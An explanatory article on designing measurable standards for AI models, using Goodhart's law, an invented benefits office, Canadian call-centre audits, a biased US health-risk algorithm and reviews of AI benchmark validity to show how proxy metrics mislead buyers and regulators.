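# Designing measurable standards for AI models so that proxy metrics do not mislead institutions

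## What a measurable standard is and why a proxy can mislead

A measurable standard for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a metric together with a pass mark, a test procedure and a stated consequence. Institutions set such standards because they can seldom observe the outcome they care about when they have to make a decision. For example, a public body that buys an AI assistant wants people to receive the help they are legally entitled to, but that outcome shows up months later, if anyone records it at all. The body therefore judges the assistant by a proxy it can count now, such as correct answers on a test. The proxy can mislead if it never tracked the outcome, or if it stopped doing so once people gained something by raising the count.

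### The terms, with an invented example

In this invented example, a benefits office handles 200,000 conversations a year with claimants and is comparing ten AI assistants that could take over part of the work. One supplier advertises that its assistant scores 97% on a public benchmark and closes 70% of conversations without staff.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the invented office |
|---|---|---|
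| Goal | What the institution wants to happen in the world | Eligible people receive the right payment |
| Construct | The quality that a test's designers want to measure | Accuracy of the assistant's advice |
| Metric | A defined calculation that turns observations into a number | Share of sampled answers that a benefits expert marks correct |
| Proxy | A metric that stands in for a goal or construct nobody can measure directly | Share of conversations closed without staff |
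| Benchmark | A fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, for comparing AI models | The public questions and answer key behind the 97% |
| Pass mark | The value of a metric at which a decision changes; also called a threshold | 95% of sampled answers correct |
| Measurable standard | A metric with a pass mark, a test procedure and a stated consequence | Experts mark 500 sampled answers; below 95% correct, the office does not buy |

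Whether a metric is a proxy depends on how someone uses it. The share of conversations closed without staff measures staff workload quite directly. It becomes a proxy when the office reads it as a sign that claimants got what they needed.

A benchmark is only one part of a standard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that researchers take to represent a task or capability and use to compare models. This definition includes neither a passing score nor a consequence for models that fall short, so the supplier's 97% has no consequence until the office decides on one.

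### Four decisions that turn on a number

The invented office has to make a buying decision. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmark scores are central to the release and marketing of new AI tools. Buyers want ratings that let them compare products.

A developer or regulator also has to approve a model's release. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco describe the usual tools: benchmarks for capability, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weak points), and evaluation frameworks for certifying safety and legal compliance before anyone uses the system.

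Numbers can also trigger legal duties. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental in deciding which models fall into that class, and to matter when providers of high-risk systems have to show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The last use is monitoring a system that people already rely on, and this is where practice is weakest. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that evaluation before release had grown sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Gasser and colleagues make this finding central to their argument.

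One score can inform several of these decisions, but the consequences of an error differ greatly between them. Developers run benchmarks regularly because they are an inexpensive way to track progress during development. A developer who misreads a score loses some training time, while an office that buys a model because of the same score may misadvise thousands of claimants.

### Where the warning comes from

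Evaluators of social programmes faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process they wanted to monitor, a principle now called Campbell's law. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be good indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value when the scores become the aim of the teaching.

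The British economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea independently and, according to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), after Campbell. In the early 1970s, central banks looked for an intermediate quantity they could steer to control inflation. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes not adjusted for inflation). By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of this, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

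At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. The remark is easiest to find in the 1984 reprint of his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. He meant it as a joke and, by his own account, based it on limited observation without deeper analysis.

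The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities, where she credited Keith Hoskin, who had phrased the idea in much the same way a year earlier. Her version is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers any measure and any target, and more absolute. Oliver Braganza, who studies the failure of proxies across biology, economics and AI, takes a milder view in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He argues that pressure pushes a measure away from its goal but need not make it useless, because other forces limit the divergence. For example, a firm whose internal performance indicators no longer reflect reality eventually loses its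 customers.

The evidence better fits the milder reading of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. An institution has to find out how much less reliable each metric becomes, and how soon.

### Who pushes on an AI metric

Optimisation pressure is how strongly people or training processes push to raise a number. Developers have plenty of reason to seek high benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a poor result on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped to cause a long shortage of AI funding, and that a neural network's victory on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 started the boom in deep learning. Companies therefore spend heavily to raise their scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on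 computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

Suppliers can make a product appear to perform better by choosing which results to advertise and how to configure it for a trial. Managers on the buying side also have a reason to favour good figures, since a manager with a savings target gains from a high closure rate, whatever happens to the claimants. Goodhart observed that public authorities generally want to show that they have met the targets they set, and that they may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, to claim success.

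Unlike a school or hospital, an AI model goes through one round of optimisation against a proxy during training, before any buyer applies a second. A developer writes an objective function, a formula that scores the model's outputs, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the score. Braganza points out that the objective function is itself a proxy, because it often seems impossible to capture complex human goals in mathematics.

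When a school is under pressure to improve its exam results, somebody has to work out what the exam rewards, redesign the lessons around it and persuade the other teachers to go along. Some will not bother, and others will refuse. AI training does not need this human step, because the procedure strengthens anything that raises the score, including shortcuts that no person has noticed. Gasser and colleagues argue persuasively that this missing step sets AI apart from older cases. But running a benchmark on a finished model ordinarily leaves the model unchanged, so they go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still under way. The benchmark shapes models between tests, when a developer trains on tasks that resemble it, or keeps whichever version scored best and builds the next one from it.

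Scale also matters, because an AI assistant that learns to rush people does so in every conversation it handles, while a human adviser with the same habit affects only her own callers.

### Numbers that never fitted and numbers that stopped fitting

The two faults need different fixes. An institution needs a better metric if its current one never measured the goal. But if the metric worked until someone had a reason to raise it, a better one may fail for the same reason, so the institution has to examine the incentives and how it protects the test. Manheim likewise treats tying metrics more closely to the true goal as a distinct but related problem.

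The Canada Revenue Agency's telephone lines, which take questions about taxes and benefits, show both faults without any AI. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) traced that figure to surveys of less than 2% of answered calls, which left out everyone who never reached an agent. Agents answered only 10.4 million of 32.2 million calls in 2024–25, so the surveys could not cover most calls. Satisfaction is also a weak sign of accuracy, because a caller who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to complain yet. When the auditors placed test calls, agents answered general questions about individual tax correctly 17% of the time, and questions about business tax or benefits just over 54% of the time. The sample was small, at 167 calls, but the gap between satisfaction and accuracy is too wide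 to be due to chance.

At the time of an earlier audit, in 2017, the agency aimed to have agents answer 80% of calls within two minutes. Answering speed is a fair sign of access as long as every caller can join the queue. But the Auditor General found that, to meet the target, the agency blocked a large number of calls before they reached an agent or the automated service. This shortened the queue for the remaining callers and left the people who most lacked access out of the measurement.

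Individual agents faced similar incentives. The Canadian broadcaster CJME reported that accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's evaluation score, while 45% depended on keeping to schedule and on time spent handling calls. The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings in its reply, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). It also pointed to its quality programme, which had evaluated more than 100,000 calls in a year, but a large number of evaluations is reassuring only if they measure the right thing.

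Automation does not remove the problem. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports that the auditors also tried the Canada Revenue Agency's rule-based chatbot, Charlie, and got correct information about a third of the time. The agency announced that a separate chatbot, built on generative AI, would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000, but the number of pages measures coverage, not accuracy. In 2024–25 the agency also sent 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering the caller an agent. A metric like "closed without staff" could have counted many of those calls as successes.

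A metric built on accurate data can still mislead once people start responding to it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a prediction method that is trained on clean records and then applied to people who alter their details, at some cost to themselves, to get a more favourable prediction. The predictions become biased although nothing was wrong with the training data. For some forms of that cost, Hennessy and Goodhart correct the bias by judging each candidate formula on the data as they would look after people had adapted to it.

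Both faults are possible in the invented office. The 97% score may have been a poor proxy from the start. If the public benchmark consists of general questions, a high score shows little about whether a part-time worker with two children will get the correct rule on housing support, even if nobody gamed the benchmark.

The 70% closure rate could start out as a usable sign and then become less reliable. Suppose that of the 140,000 conversations closed each year, 120,000 end with the claimant correctly helped and 20,000 end with a wrong answer or with someone giving up, so 86% of closed conversations are good ones. The office then ties the supplier's fee to the closure rate, and the supplier makes the option of speaking to staff harder to find. Closures rise to 80%, or 160,000 conversations, but the number of people correctly helped stays at 120,000. The good share of closed conversations falls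 to 75%, and the number that end with a wrong answer or with someone giving up doubles to 40,000 a year, even though the rate that sets the supplier's fee has risen by ten percentage points.

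## Stating the decision and the goal behind it

The invented benefits office tied a supplier's fee to the closure rate before anyone had written down what the assistant was for. Writing that down takes about a page, and an institution should do it before it looks at any scores. The page needs six entries:

1. The decision, with its alternatives. The office could buy an assistant for all its conversations, buy one for simple questions only, or keep its present service.
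2. Who takes the decision. This has to be a person or committee with the power to refuse.
3. The claim about the model that would justify the decision. "Scores 97% on a benchmark" justifies nothing by itself. "Solves claimants' problems at least as often as our present service" would justify a purchase, and it could turn out to be false.
4. The goal, described as something that happens to people, without mentioning any figure the institution already collects.
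5. The people affected, including those who never use the system, such as the staff who pick up the conversations it gets wrong.
6. The harms that would count as failure even if the average result were good.

It makes sense to ask whether the decision needs a number, and which one, only after stating the decision and the goal behind it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends a similar order in its *Best Practice* (2026). It advises outside evaluators to settle why they are evaluating, and then to define what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. It also warns that deciding to mark answers automatically can push evaluators towards qualities that a machine can score easily. Convenient data has the same effect. The office's software already logs closures, so closures are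 the first thing anyone suggests measuring.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

US health care offers a well-documented case of a convenient figure replacing the goal. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. Optum sold it, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

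The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

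Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, when the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

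The cause was the developers' choice of outcome. They wanted to find patients with high needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. It predicted spending fairly evenly for Black and White patients, who at the median score cost $5,147 and $4,995 a year, respectively. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from using care even when they are insured, and to mistrust and bias in dealings with doctors. Low spending could therefore mean good health or unmet need. A hospital that checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

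Cost was a defensible choice because sicker patients cost more on average and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used algorithms. But saving money and helping the sickest patients are different goals, and adopting a cost target does not settle which one a programme should pursue.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data, each with a different target, and tested them on the remaining third.

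| What the algorithm learned to predict | Share of all costs found in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own target, and none did badly on the others. They would have looked nearly interchangeable by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the share of Black patients was almost twice as high with one as with another. The simulated 46.5% is harder to reach because the simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which no algorithm can know in advance.

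Human review corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This result came from the manufacturer's data before a planned release, so it does not show that any patient received better care.

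### What later work added

The algorithm in that study is more than a decade old, but researchers still use its data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available predictors and one without past spending and demographic details, leaving 128. They then counted how many of the patients each model would have enrolled had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model would have enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and more Black patients.

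The extra predictors made the result worse because they helped the model predict spending, including the part unrelated to need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. A predictor should be left out if, with the other predictors held fixed, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule requires knowing or assuming how the predictor relates to the true outcome, so the institution still has to say what that outcome is.

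Counting chronic conditions gives a better proxy than cost, but an imperfect one. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) warns that estimates built on diagnosed conditions understate disparities if doctors underdiagnose minority patients. The improved target would have the same problem, since a patient who never sees a doctor has few recorded conditions.

Checking for a distorted target may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the available targets using 1,024 patient records, 3% of the data. But AEquity can only compare outcomes already recorded.

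US law has also moved towards regulating the organisations that use such tools. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination in the use of tools that support patient care decisions. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools* notes that the rule covers even paper flowcharts. In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the rule to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026).

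*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a validity test can show that a measure captures the quality it claims to capture, even though that quality may be the wrong one to pursue. For example, a hospital could have an excellent measure of future spending and still be using it for the wrong purpose.

### Watch time, test scores and long words

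Thomas and Uminsky (2020) collect similar cases from other fields in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. Google judged YouTube by the hours people spent watching, reasoning that people who watch more are happier with what they find. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who come to believe that other media are lying keep watching YouTube. His account is plausible, but it does not show how much of the viewing happened for this reason.

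American school systems rated teachers by their pupils' test scores. Some teachers and principals responded by altering scores. An honest teacher who took over those pupils the next year could appear to have made them perform worse, and some good teachers lost their jobs.

Essay-grading software, which at least 22 US states were using at the time, based its grades mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish that used many sophisticated words.

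A written goal would have helped in these cases, because "pupils learn more" is visibly different from "scores go up", but it would not have been enough. The US bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured this by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to sell, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The goal was reasonable, but in their daily work employees pursued the measure instead.

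Thomas and Uminsky propose three remedies: use several metrics without combining them into one score, pair them with qualitative accounts of people's experience, and involve the people the system will affect most. Their evidence for the failures is stronger than their evidence for the remedies. For example, they cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This shows that a firm can make such a change, but not that its lawyers then behaved better.

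### When the committee wants different things

Writing down one goal is difficult when the decision-makers have several. Manheim points out that committee members may have goals so different that no single metric tracks all of them. If they agree on a metric without resolving the conflict, the incentives it creates may make no sense. He thinks this is often worse than doing nothing.

The invented office's closure rate was a compromise of this kind. Three people could agree on it because each read a different goal into it. The finance director liked it because it meant savings, the head of service because it seemed to mean quick help, and the legal adviser because a closed conversation suggested a satisfied claimant.

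Manheim's remedy is structured discussion that leads to a solution everyone finds acceptable, even if nobody finds it ideal. Members can start by writing down their goals separately and then testing them on a case where the goals conflict. Suppose one assistant would save £400,000 a year but leave 2,000 more claimants with a wrong answer than the present service does. The finance director would buy it, but the head of service would not. After some argument, the committee agrees to consider savings only when choosing between assistants that solve at least as many problems as the present service. The finance director gives up some possible savings but now knows which ones are still available.

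Such discussions take time, and Manheim thinks the more elaborate methods are poorly suited to small decisions. An office choosing a tool to format its letters can let one manager decide.

### When to do without a number

Sometimes the discussion shows that no metric will help. Manheim would abandon measurement where the harm from perverse incentives exceeds the benefit of better motivation, or where measuring costs more than the improvement is worth. Similarly, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that a more accurate model for predicting crime would not resolve many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system, and could hide problems in how police forces work.

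A measurement is also unnecessary if no possible result would change the decision. The invented office has already decided that only staff may refuse a benefit, so it does not need to know how accurately the assistants would refuse benefits. It will always connect claimants in immediate danger to a person, so it does not need to measure how well the assistants would handle them alone. The contract should settle whether a supplier may reuse claimants' data, so that needs no measurement either.

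A middle course is to measure without attaching a reward. An employer can use performance figures to find out who needs help and who could mentor them, rather than to decide bonuses. Manheim warns that such figures rarely stay harmless. The United Kingdom introduced a phonics check to identify young children at risk of reading difficulties, and it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. An institution that chooses this course should therefore write down what nobody may use the figures for.

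### Asking the people affected

People who live with a system often know how a measure will go wrong. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, argues that most teachers could have foreseen the damage from ratings based mainly on test scores. This is likely, although it is easier to say in hindsight. Affected people also have a claim to be heard even if they are poor forecasters, because a badly chosen goal harms them.

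But consultation takes time and money, and AI systems are opaque and change quickly, which makes it hard for outsiders to contribute. Consultation can also be an empty formality. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 121 articles and found that few challenged the authority of experts. The articles focused on the process of participation and left out participants' influence. Many treated citizens as satisfied users of an efficient service, and counted their satisfaction as participation. Adebamowo and colleagues count token consultation among the least reliable signs that a community has any real say, because it is easy to produce.

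A small consultation that can influence the decision is therefore worth more than a large one that can't. The invented office invites twelve claimants and four frontline advisers to two two-hour sessions. It pays the claimants £25 an hour, £1,200 in all, and promises to record what it changes and which requests it refuses. The claimants explain that the assistant often answers the question they typed but misses the problem behind it, so the office decides to judge whether the assistant solved the problem. The advisers add that people with limited English tend to give up without complaining, so the office agrees to count an abandoned conversation as unsolved unless it learns otherwise. It refuses a request to telephone every claimant afterwards, which would mean 200,000 calls a year. If the record had contained no changes, the committee would have had good reason to suspect that the sessions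 were for show.

### The office's one-page specification

The office can now replace "closed without staff" with a goal.

| Entry | What the invented office writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy one of ten assistants for all conversations, buy one for simple questions only, or keep the present service |
| Who decides | The head of service, on the committee's advice |
| Claim that would justify buying | With staff taking over where necessary, the assistant leaves at least as large a share of claimants with their problem solved correctly as the present service does |
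| Goal | The claimant's problem was solved correctly |
| What counts as solved | The claimant gets the right payment, a correct refusal, or a correct next step in time to act on it, whether from the assistant or from staff |
| What counts as unsolved | Wrong or late advice, and abandoned conversations unless the office learns otherwise |
| People affected | Claimants, including those who cannot use the assistant; carers who write for them; frontline advisers |
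| Harms that count as failure | Claimants lose money or miss a deadline through wrong advice; claimants cannot reach staff; one group does clearly worse than before |
| Settled without a number | Only staff refuse benefits; people in immediate danger go straight to a person; the supplier may not reuse claimants' data |
| Place of savings | They count only between assistants that meet the claim |

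The new goal counts handing a difficult case to staff as a success, while the closure rate counted it as a failure, and this changes how the office interprets its earlier figures. Suppose staff solve 90% of the conversations that reach them. Before the supplier made the staff option harder to find, the assistant solved 120,000 problems a year and staff solved 54,000 of the 60,000 they received, so 87% of all 200,000 conversations ended well. Afterwards the assistant still solved 120,000, but only 40,000 conversations reached staff, who solved 36,000. The share that ended well fell to 78%, while the closure rate rose from 70% to 80%. The office cannot calculate the 87% or the 78% from its logs, because the software records when a conversation closes but not whether the advice was right.

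## Choosing a metric and testing whether it measures the goal

The invented benefits office cannot tell from its logs whether the advice was right, so it has to collect that information itself. It tries one assistant for a month and follows up 200 conversations. A caseworker checks whether each conversation ended with the claimant's problem solved, as defined in the office's one-page specification, by reading the claimant's file and phoning the claimant if the file leaves any doubt.

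| How the conversation ended (invented figures) | Conversations | Problem solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without staff | 140 | 84 | 60% |
| Passed to staff | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| All | 200 | 132 | 66% |

The supplier's advertised closure rate is accurate, since 140 of 200 conversations is 70%. But as a sign that a claimant got help, closure points the wrong way, because conversations that reached staff ended well more often. The phi coefficient measures how strongly two yes-or-no facts go together, from −1 (one is present exactly when the other is absent) to +1 (they always match). With 56 unsolved conversations among those closed and 12 among those passed to staff, it is slightly negative:

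(84 × 12 − 56 × 48) ÷ √(140 × 60 × 132 × 68) ≈ −0.19

The office had assumed in its earlier calculations that 86% of closed conversations ended well. The trial estimate is 60%, with a sampling error of several percentage points.

The trial shows that the office should not count a closed conversation as a solved problem. If the assistant had kept all 60 of the conversations it passed on, and solved 60% of them, the closure rate would have reached 100% while the number of solved problems would have fallen from 132 to 120. The trial does not prove that staff give better advice, because staff and the assistant dealt with different cases. The comparison understates how good the staff are if claimants with complicated problems ask for staff more often, and overstates it if claimants who give up easily never reach staff. The trial also does not show that an assistant with a higher closure rate solves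 fewer problems than its rivals. The office could learn that only by following up conversations from several assistants.

### Five questions about a metric

Validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a framework for judging claims about AI, gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since olympiad problems often need similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. That claim may still be true, but it needs evidence beyond olympiad scores.

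The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that claims about AI often name a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, when the benchmark measured only accuracy at answering maths problems. Anyone can observe accuracy on a particular textbook directly, but people have to define mathematical reasoning before they can test it.

A buyer or regulator who has written down the claim can then ask five questions about the evidence for it.

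| Type of validity | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test items cover the cases that matter? | A comparison of the test's topics with real cases, and an expert's reading of a sample of items |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with, or predict, an outcome recorded separately? | Scores and outcomes for the same conversations or the same models |
| Convergent | Do other tests of the same construct give similar results? | Results for the same models on at least two such tests |
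| Discriminant | Can the test tell this construct apart from others? | Weak links with tests of unrelated qualities, such as polished writing |
| External | Does the result hold outside the test's own conditions? | Repeat tests with other wording, languages, users and settings |

A test needs both convergent and discriminant evidence of construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Two accuracy tests can agree perfectly because both reward long answers, so agreement alone does not show that either one measures accuracy.

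The office starts with content, which takes the least effort to check. Staff sort 300 past conversations by topic and find that 45% concern a change in the claimant's circumstances, such as a new job or a partner moving in. Only 6% of the items in the public benchmark do, so the supplier's 97% is weak evidence of performance on the questions the office usually handles.

Published benchmarks have similar gaps. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a critique of the power that benchmarks hold over AI research, cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. It also cites experiments in which an average score hid a model's weakness in areas with few test items. An assistant could therefore get most questions about changed circumstances wrong and still score above 90% on the office's benchmark, because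 it has so few of those questions.

To test discriminant validity, the office runs a small experiment on its own experts. It gives them pairs of answers with the same content, one in fluent prose and one in plain fragments. If the fluent versions get higher marks, the "accuracy" score partly measures style, and the office has to change the marking instructions.

### What two reviews of benchmarks found

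Few benchmarks come with answers to these questions. In 2025, Bean and colleagues published a systematic review of 445 benchmarks for large language models. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half either used a contested definition of the concept they were supposed to measure or did not define it. For slightly fewer than half, the developers reported neither a reasoned justification nor empirical evidence that the benchmark measured that concept.

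Definitions matter because the same word can stand for several constructs. A software engineer asking about a model's mathematical ability may want to know how accurate it will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. In the office, "accurate advice" could mean that an answer agrees with the rulebook, or that it tells the claimant what to do next. An answer that quotes the right regulation but leaves the claimant unsure what to do next would meet only the first definition.

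The review shows that a buyer cannot assume somebody has already validated a benchmark. It does not support Branford and Kraft's stronger conclusion that the missing evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless or misleading. A developer who reports no validation may still have built a good test, and a buyer can check it later, as the office did with its 300 conversations.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each could detect. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only risks that researchers already knew and understood, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks, for example by automatically varying the attacks on a model. Five covered problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning that safety testers usually leave out, such as greater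 harm to vulnerable groups. Only two looked for behaviour nobody had foreseen.

It is reasonable to test known dangers first, and a buyer should worry about a model that fails these tests. But passing them is not a sign that a model is safe in general. Benchmark developers seldom guard against this misreading, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks they left out.

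The scoring was also crude. For 166 benchmarks, or 79%, the main or only result was a rate of passes and failures, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused. Such a rate counts all failures as equally bad. An assistant that fails 5 of 100 safety checks by giving the wrong opening hours scores 95%, the same as one that fails 5 by telling claimants they can ignore an appeal deadline. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and just 14 came with a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

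Yu and colleagues also warn against treating a benchmark score as a measure of how much harm a model causes. Halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer from that language. Adding more test items of the same kind would not solve this problem of criterion validity.

### Tests that measure something else

BBQ, a widely known test of social bias, shows how discriminant validity can fail. It uses multiple-choice questions that deliberately leave out information. One might mention an older and a younger applicant and ask which forgot an appointment, without giving any clue, so the right answer is that nobody can know.

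Researchers at Stanford University argue that bias tests partly measure reading comprehension when they use trick questions whose right answer is "don't know", as 林 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*. A biased model can look unbiased if it spots the trick and chooses "don't know" every time, and an unbiased model can look biased if it misses the trick and guesses. Improving a model's reading may therefore improve its bias score without changing how it treats people when it has to make a judgement.

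林 gives no figure for how much of the score depends on reading, so the finding justifies supplementing BBQ but not yet discarding it. A buyer could compare several models on BBQ and on trick questions that mention no social groups. If the two sets of scores rise and fall together, reading comprehension probably explains much of the difference in the models' BBQ scores.

The same research raises doubts about convergent and external validity. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked on *Measurement to Meaning*, says that benchmarks designed for the same purpose often contradict each other. Nearly all the leading safety benchmarks are in English. When they are translated, a model's guardrails (restrictions meant to keep its behaviour safe) may stop working, and the test becomes unreliable. The researchers use a statistical model to separate how robust a system is in any language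 from how difficult a particular prompt is. If many of an office's claimants have limited English, a safety score from an English test does not show how the assistant will behave with some of the people who most need protection.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks from across the field with a summary measure of their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with capability. The title refers to the danger that a developer will present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

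A safety test can be valid even if its scores rise with capability. A more capable assistant may misread fewer questions about medicines, which makes it safer. But a buyer who already knows a model's capability learns little from a safety score that follows it closely. Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2, which could not have helped anyone design a weapon however badly it behaved. A safety test that always favours the stronger model will miss the dangers that come with capability. The 2024 result describes the models and benchmarks of its time, so anyone relying on a newer safety score should repeat the comparison with capability.

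### Ranking models with an imperfect test

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, takes a more favourable view. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. One reason is that researchers mostly use benchmarks to decide which of two methods is better. A test's scores can be wrong for every model and still rank the models correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high still shows which of two people is heavier.

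There is good evidence for this in image recognition. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as the image benchmark ImageNet but very different in content. When they trained well-known model designs on each dataset, the designs ranked in the same order. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from this and related work that a method that improves results on several benchmark tasks tends to do better on a new task too. They add that benchmark performance does not always carry over to reliable performance in real use.

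This is a strong argument for using benchmarks to make a shortlist. The office could use its public benchmark to cut ten assistants to three, even though it does not believe the 97% figure. But the argument does not help with the office's next decision, which depends on comparing an assistant with its present service. For that, the office needs to know how well the assistant performs as well as how it ranks, because the best of ten assistants could still be worse than the staff.

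Rankings can also be unreliable. Two tests of image recognition are likely to reward the same skills because the right answers are fairly clear. Tests of bias or safety rest on disputed definitions, which may be why Koyejo finds that they contradict each other. A ranking also means little when the scores are close. If all ten assistants score between 95% and 98%, the test may be too easy to separate them, which evaluators call saturation.

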